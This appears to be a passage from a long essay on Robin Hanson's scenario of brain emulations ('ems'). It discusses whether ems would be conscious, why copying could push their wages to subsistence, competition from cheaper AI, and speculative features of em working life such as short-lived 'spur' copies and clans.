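The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter argues in a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*. Seth accepts that a simulation of a computation is itself a computation. Likewise, an em that drafts a contract has really drafted one. So an em would do some of the things a brain does but not others, such as using up oxygen. The rainstorm example shows that a good simulation isn't always enough, but we can't tell from it whether feeling is more like adding or getting wet.

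Seth thinks people who hope to be uploaded face another difficulty, because if only an extremely detailed model of the brain will do, that suggests something other than computation matters. This doesn't quite follow, since the brain might be carrying out a very complicated computation. A copy would then need a lot of detail, just as a copy of a long program needs every line.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system, and measures how far that structure is more than the sum of its parts. A network in which signals only move forward scores zero, while one with the right feedback loops in its hardware scores above zero, whatever it is made of. An em's program describes billions of neurons acting on each other, but the computer running it is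 wired much as it would be for a spreadsheet. So on this theory an em on an ordinary computer would not have its original's experiences, however faithful the program was, though it might on a machine whose circuits were physically connected like neurons. The theory is unusual in stating exactly what is sufficient for consciousness, and it is intensely controversial.

Seth's own view is a form of biological naturalism, the position that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and serve to keep the body alive. Seth thinks this is where moods and emotions come from, and why they feel good or bad. Each cell also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding itself.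 A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and its program, unlike a living thing, can stop for a million years between two steps and still be the same computation.

An em's simulated heart rate could fall to zero without threatening anything the em is physically made of. If good and bad feelings depend on a body that is really at risk, an em would lack them, and to a hedonist they are the part of consciousness that matters most for welfare.

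Seth admits he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. Some sympathetic readers also doubt parts of it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks it is probably a mistake to rely so heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

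That last complaint seems to me the most serious, and it tips the balance somewhat towards conscious ems.

People who argue that ems would not be conscious can explain how an em might lack feeling, but they have not yet explained why we should expect it to. Whether an em would be conscious is still very uncertain, and the answer could depend heavily on the hardware. An employer would buy whatever ran the em most cheaply and would have no commercial reason to pay more for circuits that made it conscious, because its work would be the same either way.

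### Can Hanson do without an answer?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that most people who discuss ems ask whether they would be conscious, but says he will look at the social implications instead. The economist Bryan Caplan, in two posts at Econlib in 2016, replied that Hanson "only pretends to dodge" the philosophy. Caplan argued that a really neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, rather than roughly 2%. He also asked why mere simulations would be conscious, and added that if they were, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish".

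Caplan's question isn't an argument, and his page count is weak evidence, because ems would do nearly all the work in Hanson's world and that is reason enough for an economist to concentrate on them. But Caplan also quotes Hanson's statement that ems "have very human-like experiences", which is not neutral on whether ems are conscious.

Hanson can predict wages and working hours without knowing whether ems feel anything, since these depend only on what ems do. An unconscious version of his uploaded contract lawyer would agree to be copied just as readily, so the population would grow just as fast. His forecast that most ems would think it good to be an em doesn't require them to be conscious either. But they would have to be conscious for that judgment to be right.

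### Why asking the em would not help

Asking an em whether it feels anything can't show whether it is conscious. A faithful copy gives the same answers as its original, so it would say yes either way. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that ems are conscious should keep that estimate after hearing one describe its headache in moving detail, because an unconscious em would give the same description as a conscious one. The same problem arises when Moravec's patient presses the button and reports no difference. Chalmers expects that people who tried such a switch would become more convinced that function is what counts, but he concedes that their reports would not be proof.

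We trust other people's reports of their feelings partly because their brains are like ours, but it is disputed whether an em is enough like us. One might object that our talk about feelings is presumably caused by feelings, so an em that reached the same words by the same steps should have feelings too. A biological naturalist can answer that in us the feeling is neural activity, which causes the words, while in an em something else causes them.

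An em's reports would still be useful for finding faults. If an em said that everything had gone dark, engineers would know that the copy was defective. But even if ems are conscious, believing an em that says it is happy also depends on Chalmers being right that how a mind functions determines what it feels.

### Suffering in the first ems

Researchers may have to decide how to treat emulations long before anyone settles whether they are conscious. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) proposes, according to BioEdge, that researchers should meanwhile assume any emulated system could have the same mental properties as its original. For animals, he suggests reasoning by analogy. If pinching a mouse's tail hurts the mouse, a researcher should treat pinching an emulated mouse's tail as though it hurts too, and should have as good a reason for doing it as they would need with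 a real mouse.

The proposal matters most for early emulations, which will probably be defective. Modellers could get the strength of some connections wrong or leave out a chemical that normally calms the brain. A human emulation with such faults might be confused or in constant pain. Sandberg worries, according to Gizmodo, that it might also be aware of its deficits. Engineers would probably run many faulty versions before they got a good one.

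A faulty em might be unable to say that it was suffering. Chalmers could dismiss Searle's case of a patient who is horrified but can't say so, because that patient's brain was working normally. In a bad emulation, the circuits for pain might work while those for speech did not, so an em's silence would not show that it was free of pain. Researchers could look for activity that goes with pain in a living brain, and Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which could block that activity without a drug's side effects. Emulating simple animals first would also help, although it would not reveal every way a human emulation could go wrong.

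Such precautions take little effort in a laboratory, but would take more in a world with billions of ems. Seth, who also thinks nobody should try to create conscious machines, warns that caring about systems that feel nothing would take attention and resources from people and animals that do feel. Sandberg's rule is meant to prevent cruelty. Assuming that an em can suffer is a good reason not to hurt it, but a much weaker reason to replace conscious humans with ems in the hope that the ems will be happy, because if the assumption is wrong, the ems will feel nothing.

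## Why might em wages fall to subsistence?

Ems would compete for work whether or not they felt anything. Hanson expects this competition to push most em wages down to subsistence, which for an em is roughly the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling. His argument depends on trained workers being cheap to copy. While a job pays more than an em costs to run, another copy is profitable, and each extra copy lowers the wage a little. The argument is strong if anyone may make copies and employers want ems at all. Governments could interrupt this process by limiting copies, although a limit would be hard to enforce. Cheap AI is a more serious problem for ems because it could hold their wages below their running costs.

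### One copy at a time

Suppose an em lawyer earns $40 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. A copy of her needs no training, so its hardware is the only large expense. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a copy with no money could borrow the price of its hardware from an investor and repay the loan from its wages, and that it might still find its life worth living while in debt. Since the copy would earn $39 an hour more than it costs to run, it should have no trouble finding a lender.

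Wages fall as copies multiply because the most valuable work is done first, leaving less valuable work for each additional copy. A few lawyers would handle only lawsuits worth millions, but if there were many more, some would dispute parking fines. Since the copies are interchangeable, an employer who can hire one for the price of a parking dispute has no reason to pay the others more.

A made-up example shows where this stops. Let the hourly wage be

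w = 40/√N

where N is the number of working ems in millions. Technology stays the same, and so does the supply of buildings, machines and land. Running an em costs 1 per hour of work, including the hardware it uses while it rests.

Suppose the hourly wage is 40/√N, where N is the number of ems in millions. One million ems would each earn 40 an hour. A hundred million would each earn 4, which still leaves a profit of 3 an hour on each new copy, so copying would continue until the wage fell to 1, at 1,600 million ems. If everyone obeyed a minimum wage of 4, copying would stop at 100 million ems, one sixteenth as many. That ratio depends on the square root, which is only an illustration. If wages fell more slowly as ems multiplied, the same minimum wage would reduce the population by an even larger share.

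If the wage equals what the last em adds to output, the rest of the output goes to whoever owns the land, machines and buildings. In millions per hour, the totals are:

| Ems (millions) | Hourly wage | Total wages | Total running cost | Left over for ems | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

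Unlimited copying produces the most output and the highest total wages, but running costs use up all of those wages. The other owners earn four times what they would under the minimum wage.

Copies of a few willing lawyers would be enough to fill the jobs, and Hanson expected many other lawyers to lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose. Moving to a trade that no em had learned wouldn't help, because investors would lend copies the money to learn any trade that paid more than an em's upkeep plus the cost of learning it.

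### Malthus without childhood

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson's book applies the same model to ems, in a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib. Caplan disagrees with much of the book but agrees on this point. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the last few centuries, but thinks it would work once people could copy minds like software.

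The model failed for humans because economies began to grow faster than populations did, partly because richer people chose to have fewer children. Humans also can't reproduce very fast. The Hutterites, an American religious group that Hanson mentions, averaged nine children per family for a century, but each child still took about twenty years to grow up. Ems could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them, and each copy would start work at once.

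Choosing to make fewer copies wouldn't protect ems in the way that smaller families helped humans. Hanson wrote that ems' values might stop copying early, if no capable em thought copies worth making at the going wage. Otherwise, copying would continue until wages fell to subsistence. He expected the second outcome, because ems willing to copy themselves at low wages would soon make up most of the population. Human parents pass on their values less reliably than ems, whose copies inherit them exactly.

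Hanson defined subsistence as the standard of living below which an em's productivity would fall so much that it could no longer afford even the lower standard. This can be more than an em needs to stay conscious and keep working. If an em drafts better contracts after an evening off, then evenings off are part of its subsistence. He expected competition to remove only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

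### How close to the cost of hardware?

In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the wage for any type of job into three parts:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff

The hardware cost includes running the hardware. The cost of training matters little in any job with many copies. If it costs 10 million to train a surgeon and a million copies share the training, each copy has to earn back only 10 over its career. The extra payoff is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job, since a single suitable em could hold out for more.

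This payoff should shrink as more people agree to a scan. Once ems from 1,000 humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful mind tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. Rest could explain part of that gap. An em that works twelve hours a day needs hardware for all twenty-four, so its hourly wage has to be at least double the hourly cost. The factor of four is a judgment that no one can check against data.

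Rare talent would not keep wages high for ems as it does for humans. A brilliant lawyer earns a lot today because there is only one of her. If she were an em, there could be as many copies of her as of any mediocre lawyer. According to the Econlib passage, ems would lose most of the extra pay that workers now get for being smarter, healthier or prettier. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since a lawyer would no longer cost much more than a janitor.

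A clan of copies could still charge extra if it were far better than any rival. If the next-best surgeons took twice as long over an operation, the best clan could ask almost twice their hourly wage. To keep its wage that high, the clan would have to stop its members from making too many copies. Hanson thought some clans might make this decision centrally and keep their wages well above the cost of another copy, much as a software company charges far more for a program than another copy costs to make. The high wage would last until somebody scanned a surgeon nearly as good.

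### Why growth does not rescue wages

Better technology would make each em more valuable to employers. In the example, suppose it doubles what they will pay, so the wage becomes 80/√N. The existing 1,600 million ems now earn 2 an hour, which makes copying profitable again. Copying continues until there are 6,400 million ems earning 1 an hour. The economy has grown fourfold, but the wage is back where it started. Wages would stay high only if technology kept improving too fast for copying to catch up.

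Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built this reasoning into a standard growth model. Output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. L adds together humans and any machines intelligent enough to replace them, including uploads. At first such machines cost too much, so computers only assist human workers and wages rise with output. Once the machines are worth buying, an investor can choose between an ordinary computer and a machine worker, and will keep buying whichever earns more until both earn the same. From then on, wages follow the price of computers down.

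Hanson chose deliberately cautious values, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, and computer prices halving every two years. World output doubles every 16 years before machines can replace workers. Afterwards, it doubles every 18 months while wages halve every two years. The number of machine workers would double about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker would fall.

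An em could survive this fall in wages because its upkeep would get cheaper at the same rate. In the model, an hour's wage always buys the same amount of computing. A human who depended on wages would be much worse off, since food prices need not fall with computer prices.

### Could the economy double every month?

In the book, Hanson estimates that the economy would double every month, making it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Caplan's 2016 review at Econlib quotes two arguments for this estimate.

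Hanson concludes from experimental 3D printers that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. These printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. In an em economy, factories could also make workers, so a shortage of labour would not limit their growth.

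He also extrapolates from history. Economic growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. After another jump of similar size, the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

This growth might not seem fast to ems. A month of clock time is about 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, so the economy would double roughly once in a human lifetime. Hanson told Gizmodo that the typical office em would run at about a kilo-em's speed so that its career could fit within one doubling.

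Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". A printer that copies its parts in a laboratory still needs raw materials, a site and planning permission. He thought there would be "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" of this kind. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

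In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the farming and industrial revolutions. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that cut its delays first might quickly dominate the world, which is a strong reason to cut them. In *Caplan Debate Status* he noted that growth rates had twice jumped more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

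Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", not just one set. Even if ems arrived, he thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

A more recent estimate falls between the two positions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that an economy run by robots with current production methods would double in about ten months if factories ran at an emergency pace, and in six months if every plant ran every hour of the week. Six months is the theoretical limit for current methods, so Hanson's one-month doubling time would require much faster methods and quick permits. But growth at even half the six-month rate would be many times faster than Caplan thought credible. He is probably right that the economy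 won't double in a month, but his one-in-a-million odds still look much too confident.

The low-wage argument requires em hardware to multiply faster than the demand for em labour, which could also happen in a slow economy. Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar point about AI workers. Doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking, whereas the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. If workers multiply and railroads don't, each extra worker adds less to output. So most of Caplan's bottlenecks would make ems poorer.

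A shortage of em hardware would keep the number of ems down and their wages up. But it would also raise the rent on hardware, because any clan could bid for it. Hardware owners would get most of the gain, and an em would benefit only if it owned the machine it ran on.

### Limits on copying and minimum wages

If copying causes low wages, a government could try to raise them by limiting copying. In a published 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson said that the only way to get wages far above the cost of making ems was to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. Hughes had called the 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted strong regulation to slow it down. Hanson replied that the population controls needed would be far more draconian than China's were at the time.

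Hanson argues in his book that effective limits would require strong global coordination and strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. The coordination has to be global because most ems would do desk work, which can be sent across borders by cable. In the example, a country with a minimum wage of 4 would compete with places where the same work cost 1. Hanson told Gizmodo that the em economy would flourish in the few places that adopted ems quickly, and that these places would soon dominate the world.

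A gap between the legal wage and the cost of running an em could lead to surveillance. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson supposes that an em costs $10 a year to create and that the market wage is $100. Many employers would then be tempted to run hidden copies, possibly against the copies' will, and keep the difference. These copies could be hidden in any box that might hold a computer, so inspectors might have to keep checking every such box.

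The surveillance argument seems overstated, because even an imperfect limit can raise wages. If hidden copies did a tenth of the work in the example, legal ems would lose a tenth of their jobs, but the rest would still earn 4 an hour. Large hidden workforces would also need a lot of electricity and cooling, and inspectors could watch the factories that make em hardware instead of searching every building. A few enslaved copies in a basement would be much harder to find, which is a serious moral problem even if it barely affects wages.

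Competition between countries is a bigger obstacle. A country that allowed unlimited copying would have cheaper labour and probably a larger economy, so each country would have a reason to leave an agreement or never join it. Countries that limited copying could refuse to buy em work from those that didn't, but they would give up many cheap goods and might still fall behind militarily. An early agreement might hold while only a few countries could make ems. It would be much harder to negotiate once a billion ems depended on the jobs it would abolish.

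### Could clans bargain together?

Ems could also try to limit their own numbers. If all the ems in the example bargained as one, they would maximize their total income after running costs by stopping at 400 million. Each would then earn 2, twice the competitive wage, without any help from a government.

But each clan would do better by cheating. Suppose a clan with 400,000 members secretly adds 10 million copies. The wage falls from 2 to about 1.98. The new copies earn nearly 10 million an hour more than they cost to run, while the clan's original members lose only about 10,000 an hour in total. Other clans bear almost all of the wage loss, and they have the same reason to cheat.

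Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, whose members would trust each other more than identical twins do. This trust might make it fairly easy for a clan to control its numbers. But to hold up wages, the thousand clans would also have to trust one another and keep out anyone new who volunteered for a scan. A participant in the discussion of *"Evicting" brain emulations* doubts that even copies of the same person would cooperate well enough to do this, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

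A clan may not want to keep wages high. Hanson compared an em that makes copies who will be poor to parents who give up a life of leisure to have children. An em that cares about how many of its copies exist may prefer 16 copies earning 1 an hour to a single copy earning 4.

### Income from capital

Low wages don't make people poor if they have another income. The owners of land, machines and buildings gain from copying, and at first those owners would be human. Hanson argued in 1994 that people with ordinary savings could stop working and still get richer, provided they held a broad mix of assets rather than just their own skills and perhaps a house. Caplan summed up his agreement with Hanson on this in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Simon is the economist Julian Simon, who argued that a growing population makes people richer. Humans with no assets would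 depend on charity or the state.

Ems could own capital too. At the end of the example, the other owners receive 1,600 million an hour, as much as all the ems earn. If the ems owned everything and shared it equally, each would have 2 an hour to live on instead of 1. But this would be hard to sustain. An em that makes a copy must either split its savings or let the copy start with nothing, and many copies would start in debt. Hanson also expects selection to favour lineages that invest in whatever brings the greatest long-term return, including more copies. Ems that spent their dividends on a comfortable life would gradually become a smaller share of the population.

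Hughes proposed a basic income. For humans this is straightforward, if expensive, because nobody can create a million adult claimants overnight. But if a government paid 1 an hour to every em in the example, ems would no longer need a wage to survive, so copying would continue far beyond 1,600 million until the money ran out. The government would also have to limit copies, or pay each clan a fixed sum regardless of its size.

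Paying by clan makes it unclear who counts as poor. Hanson pointed out to Hughes that the most-copied ems would have the lowest income per head, but their clans would be among the largest and most successful. A tax on copying to fund human pensions would take money from individual ems who had very little and give it to humans who had much more.

### If AI does the same work for less

So far the wage has stopped falling at 1, because at any lower wage nobody would pay to run another em. If an AI can do an em's work for 0.5 an hour, employers keep adding AI until they have the equivalent of 6,400 million workers and the last one is worth only 0.5 an hour. An em can still get work at that wage, but it costs 1 an hour to run, so it loses 0.5 for every hour it works.

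None of the remedies for low wages would help here. A limit of 100 million ems supported a wage of 4 before, but now the wage stays at 0.5 because AI does the work that additional ems would have done. A minimum wage would only give employers another reason to choose AI. A government that wanted to protect ems' jobs would have to restrict AI as well.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) describe the same mechanism for humans in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. The cost of a machine that can do a job caps the wage for that job. They call labour "economically redundant" when this cap falls below the cost of keeping a human alive. Ems would be redundant in this sense once the cap fell below the cost of running them.

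Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) offers a way to tell when that would happen. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at the value of the computing that a worker saves. If the best AI needs *a* units of computing to do an hour's work, and each unit costs *p*, nobody will pay a worker more than *p* × *a* for that hour.

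If an em also needs *e* units of computing for an hour's work, that hour costs *p* × *e*, so the em can support itself only if *a* is at least as large as *e*. The price of computing cancels out if the em and the rival AI run on the same hardware. Cheaper computers would not save the em's job, because they would make its rival cheaper too. Without any other AI, the em is itself the cheapest program that can do the work, so *a* equals *e* and the wage equals the running cost, which makes Hanson's result a special case.

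AI would probably need less computing than an em for most desk work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. An em has to run nearly all of that brain even when it is checking a contract, including the parts that handle balance and smell, while an AI needs only the computing that the task requires. For some jobs the brain's evolved design may still be the cheapest to run, but AI developers would have a strong incentive to find a cheaper one.

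Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so ems would have something to sell. They would do best to specialise in the work at which AI is least efficient, as workers do in Restrepo's model. The principle is a common objection to the claim that em wages might fall to subsistence, but it doesn't guarantee that ems' work would sell for enough to cover their upkeep.

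Restrepo is more hopeful about humans. In his model, average human wages end up at least as high as before advanced AI, because a group of people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Ems couldn't rely on this option, because they would need to take computers into the zone to run on, and demand from AI would be pushing up the price of computers. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails for humans too if they compete with AI for some other scarce resource, such as land or energy.

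*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* offers another reason for hope that doesn't apply to ems. It describes an economy that can run without any workers, but in which labour and machines still complement each other somewhat, so wages rise as machines accumulate. Human workers would keep this gain because their numbers grow slowly. If the workers were ems, higher wages would lead to more copying until the gain disappeared.

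Some customers might insist on an em. Korinek and Juelfs expect "nostalgic" jobs, in which people hire a human just for being human, and some customers might similarly want a therapist or priest whose mind came from a real person. This preference could keep ems employed, but it wouldn't make them rich, because copies of the therapist would compete with each other until the wage fell back to near 1. Only a customer who wanted one particular em and refused its copies would have to pay more.

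Wages could fall suddenly. In Restrepo's model, if computing is plentiful and AI lacks only a better algorithm, the wage for a skill drops at once when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. If computing is scarce, the wage falls gradually. In either case, ems already on subsistence wages could not live on less, so an AI that was only 10% cheaper would be enough to put them out of work.

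An em that lost its job might not have to stop running. At a thousandth of human speed, it would need only about a thousandth of the income, so modest savings or a patron could support it for a long time. But it would no longer earn enough to pay for its existence, and neither an employer nor a lender would have a financial reason to make another copy.

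## What would a working em's life be like?

Hanson predicts that if employers wanted ems and competition pushed wages close to the cost of hardware, ems would live comfortable, sociable lives but spend most of their time at work. The typical em would be a copy of an exceptionally able person and have a subjective age of 50 or more. It would work in a pleasant virtual office with colleagues it already knew well, and would probably exist for only a few hours.

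Some of this follows fairly directly from cheap copying and low wages. Employers who pay for hardware by the hour have good reason to copy the best workers, to train one em and copy it instead of training a million, and to avoid paying for sleep. Predictions about how ems would feel about their copies or find love are much closer to guesswork. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch notes that Hanson's own estimate in the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Hanson defends the book by saying that he rarely combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject many of them and still accept most of the book.

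### From one scan to a million workers

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects between a few hundred and 1,000 scanned humans to supply the whole em workforce. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, in jobs such as law and software engineering where many employers could use copies of the same person. There would be less demand for chief executives.

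These people would have learned their habits in the human economy, so companies would soon prefer someone young enough to adapt to the em economy. Early scans would destroy the brain, so a company would have to ask the parents of a promising five-year-old for permission to scan their child. Hanson expects conflict over this, which seems to understate how strongly people would object.

Because ems can be copied, a company might train a hundred of them as surgeons in a hundred different ways, then copy only the best one. It can afford to spend heavily on the trainees and accept many failures, because the cost is spread across all the copies. Once the copies are working, however, it wants them all to be equally reliable. Copying would also make children rare, and Hanson expects them to be rather like celebrities, since so many later ems would know the details of their lives.

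Most ems would therefore start life in the middle of a career. An em could find out how older copies of itself had fared in the same job and the same marriage, which would be much better evidence than a human has before choosing a job or a spouse.

Hanson also predicts that ems would tend to be married, religious and early risers, because productive people today tend to be. This prediction is weaker, since a trait that helps a human's career may not help an em's.

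### The working day

Hanson's 12-hour workday is at the top of the range he gives in Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, which is 8 to 12 hours of work followed by 12 to 16 hours of rest.

An em's office would be beautiful, because a handsome virtual room costs no more to compute than a grimy one. It would also have to be dull enough to ignore, so ems would save more spectacular scenery for after work. Perhaps a fifth of jobs would need a physical body, which an em could switch into for the job and out of for a coffee break. In virtual reality, an em need never be hungry, ill or in severe pain. Its luxuries could not include a large household of clever servants, however, since each servant's mind would cost about as much to run as the em's own.

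Most of this comfort comes from having no biological body, provided that whoever controls the hardware wants the em to be comfortable. In a more speculative passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson suggests that ems might come to accept temporary mental illness as an excuse for avoiding unwelcome duties, since they could no longer pretend to have a cold.

Ems might have little privacy. Hanson expects them to keep audio and video recordings of their lives, and thinks teammates might read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching parts of their brains into matching states. An em could never be sure that a strange event at work was real, since it would have agreed to occasional simulations. He expects this doubt to make ems especially loyal when something unusual happens.

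### Spurs

A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task, usually lasting a working day or less, after which the copy ends or retires. Spurs need less hardware than ordinary ems because they hardly rest. A spur that starts fresh in the morning and ends when the task is done uses only about one hour of hardware for every hour of work, while an ordinary em uses two or three. Klein, who interviewed Hanson for an MIT research group, reports that Hanson thinks most ems would be spurs lasting a few hours.

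In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives the example of an em surgeon. The em sleeps well for one night, and the hospital saves a copy as it wakes. The hospital runs that copy until it begins to tire, lets it finish the operation, then deletes it and starts the saved copy again for the next patient, so the surgeon never needs another night's sleep. A single holiday would work the same way, since every later copy would feel as if it had just returned.

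Alexander also quotes the book's figures on fatigue. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so an hour's work lowers performance by about 6% and takes about six minutes of rest to recover from. This is partly why Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour.

The main drawback is that the original does not learn from the spur's work. A spur can write a report or leave a video, and an employer can archive the spur and revive it if a client has a question two weeks later. These measures would be enough for a routine operation but not for a scientist whose work builds on last month's mistakes. But if Hanson is right that minds become less flexible as they accumulate experience, the original would stay adaptable for longer by not taking on the spur's experience.

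Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Every day, 1,000 copies each did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. Together they worked 2,000 hours, and the survivor had the other 22 hours of the day to itself. The plumber's free time and sleep added only about 1% to the cost of the work, yet they fill most of its memory. Hanson says such an em would be fooling itself a little, though it would know the truth if asked.

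Some spurs would be useful because they end. A counsellor's spur could hear a client's secrets and end before it could repeat them. If a president wanted to justify a war without revealing state secrets, a copy of the president could explain the reasons to a copy of a doubtful citizen inside a sealed "safe". Only a yes or no from the citizen's copy would come out.

The savings from spurs are easy to calculate, but the share of work they would do depends on how many jobs don't require the worker to remember them afterward and how many ems are willing to make spurs. Hanson predicts that ems would think of a spur's day as something they will not remember rather than as a death, though people disagree about whether ending a spur harms it.

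### Teams and clans

Colleagues would be annoyed if an em kept forgetting what they had told it. Hanson's solution is to copy the whole team, let the copies work together, and end or retire them together. In jobs that need huge numbers of workers, these teams would almost never break up and would mostly socialise among themselves. An em copied with its team would keep its friends, though it might have to share its local park with other copies of the team or move to a duplicate park. In more specialised jobs, colleagues would come and go more as they do now.

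Most teams would include only one copy of any person. An em would deal with its other copies mainly through its clan, the group of all copies descended from one scanned human. Hanson expects trust within clans, so a clan could lend its members money, negotiate their wages and take responsibility for harm they caused, much like an insurer. It could also advise them through a voice in the ear, using statistics from copies who had faced the same choice.

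Clans would probably pool money and information, since members know each other's abilities so well. It is harder to say whether they would like each other. Hanson told Future Thinkers that feelings towards one's copies were among the hardest things to imagine and that he probably "didn't get it that right". He thinks clans might discourage open arguments and even keep members out of each other's sight, so that they don't feel like rivals.

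Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the bond to go further, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Caplan doubts that clans would form at all, because he expects employers to choose robot-like people who care mainly about their owners' interests. All three predictions depend on which personalities get copied most, which nobody can observe yet.

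### Love between copies

Ems would have human minds, so they would presumably still want lovers. Because they would reproduce by copying, society would have less reason to regulate sex. A clan could tell a member how often its other copies had got on with copies of the person that member was attracted to, and what those couples usually quarrelled about.

Copying also creates a problem for couples. If employers want ten copies of one partner and only one of the other, nine of the ten will remember a spouse they no longer have. The partner in demand could instead make ten spurs each morning, and the original could go home every evening. Hanson also imagines "open source lovers", ems that anyone may copy for company, although somebody would still have to pay for the hardware. These ideas are ingenious guesses, and little else in the scenario depends on them.

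### Fast bosses and distant friends

Hanson's typical em, the kilo-em, is fast enough to fit its career into one doubling of the economy, but a much faster em would notice delays when talking to someone across the city. A kilo-em reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two kilo-ems can exchange a remark and a reply without a noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other.

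Other speeds would suit other jobs. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Fast Em Bosses* that managers would run fast because one quick mind can coordinate many tasks and win arguments with slower minds. A single very fast em might fill the top thousand management jobs in a large firm. Subordinates would speed up temporarily for meetings, and the boss might expect to see their emotions while hiding its own.

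Ems would often run fast during their leisure too. A week's holiday takes the same amount of computing at any speed, but an em that worked at human speed could take the holiday 1,000 times faster and be back at work in ten minutes.

People who talk often need to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects most ems to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below. Suppose two friends aged 50 take jobs one step apart. When the slower one turns 51, the faster one will be 58. The slower friend could rent faster hardware for an evening, but if the faster one wanted dinner together every day, the slower one would have to eat eight dinners a day. Friends would drift apart. Whole cultures would too, because the music a visitor brought back from a faster group would already be out of fashion there.

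Alexander imagines a larger speed gap between two lovers. He has to take a job at 10,000 times human speed, while her employer will pay for only 100 times. A pause that lasts ten seconds for her would last almost 17 minutes for him. She eventually lets him run a fast copy of her when he is lonely, though this may not comfort the original.

Hanson expects ems to be divided into classes by speed, with faster ems tending to be richer and to hold the senior jobs. Ems would run at different speeds because their work and incomes differ, but ranking them by speed assumes that they would admire what people admire now, and the factor of eight is a guess.

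### Retiring on ten dollars

An em's hardware is replaceable, but Hanson expects its mind to become rigid with experience, as old software becomes hard to change. After somewhere between one and a few subjective centuries, it could no longer compete with younger workers. Nobody has lived long enough to test this. An em that had to retire could save money by slowing down, and the speed it could afford forever, as a fraction of human speed, would be

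speed = (savings × annual return) ÷ annual cost at human speed

Alexander gives the example of an em that has $10 in savings, earns a 1% return and costs $100 a year to run at human speed. Its income is $0.10 a year, which pays for one thousandth of human speed. A subjective week then takes 1,000 calendar weeks, or about 19 years. For the same money, the em could instead run at full human speed for one week every 19 years and be in storage in between.

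Storage limits this. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that the main costs of running an em are computing and memory, and an em needs its memory however slowly it thinks. If storage took half of the $0.10, the em could afford only one two-thousandth of human speed. Alternatively, 1,000 copies could pool their savings, pick one at random and delete the rest. The remaining copy would have $10,000 and could live at human speed on the interest.

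A 1% return is far too low for Hanson's scenario, in which capital doubles every month. $10 would earn another $10 in its first month, while running for a month at human speed costs only $8.33. An em with even small savings could retire comfortably if it didn't mind being 1,000 times slower than the workers, but many ems would have no savings.

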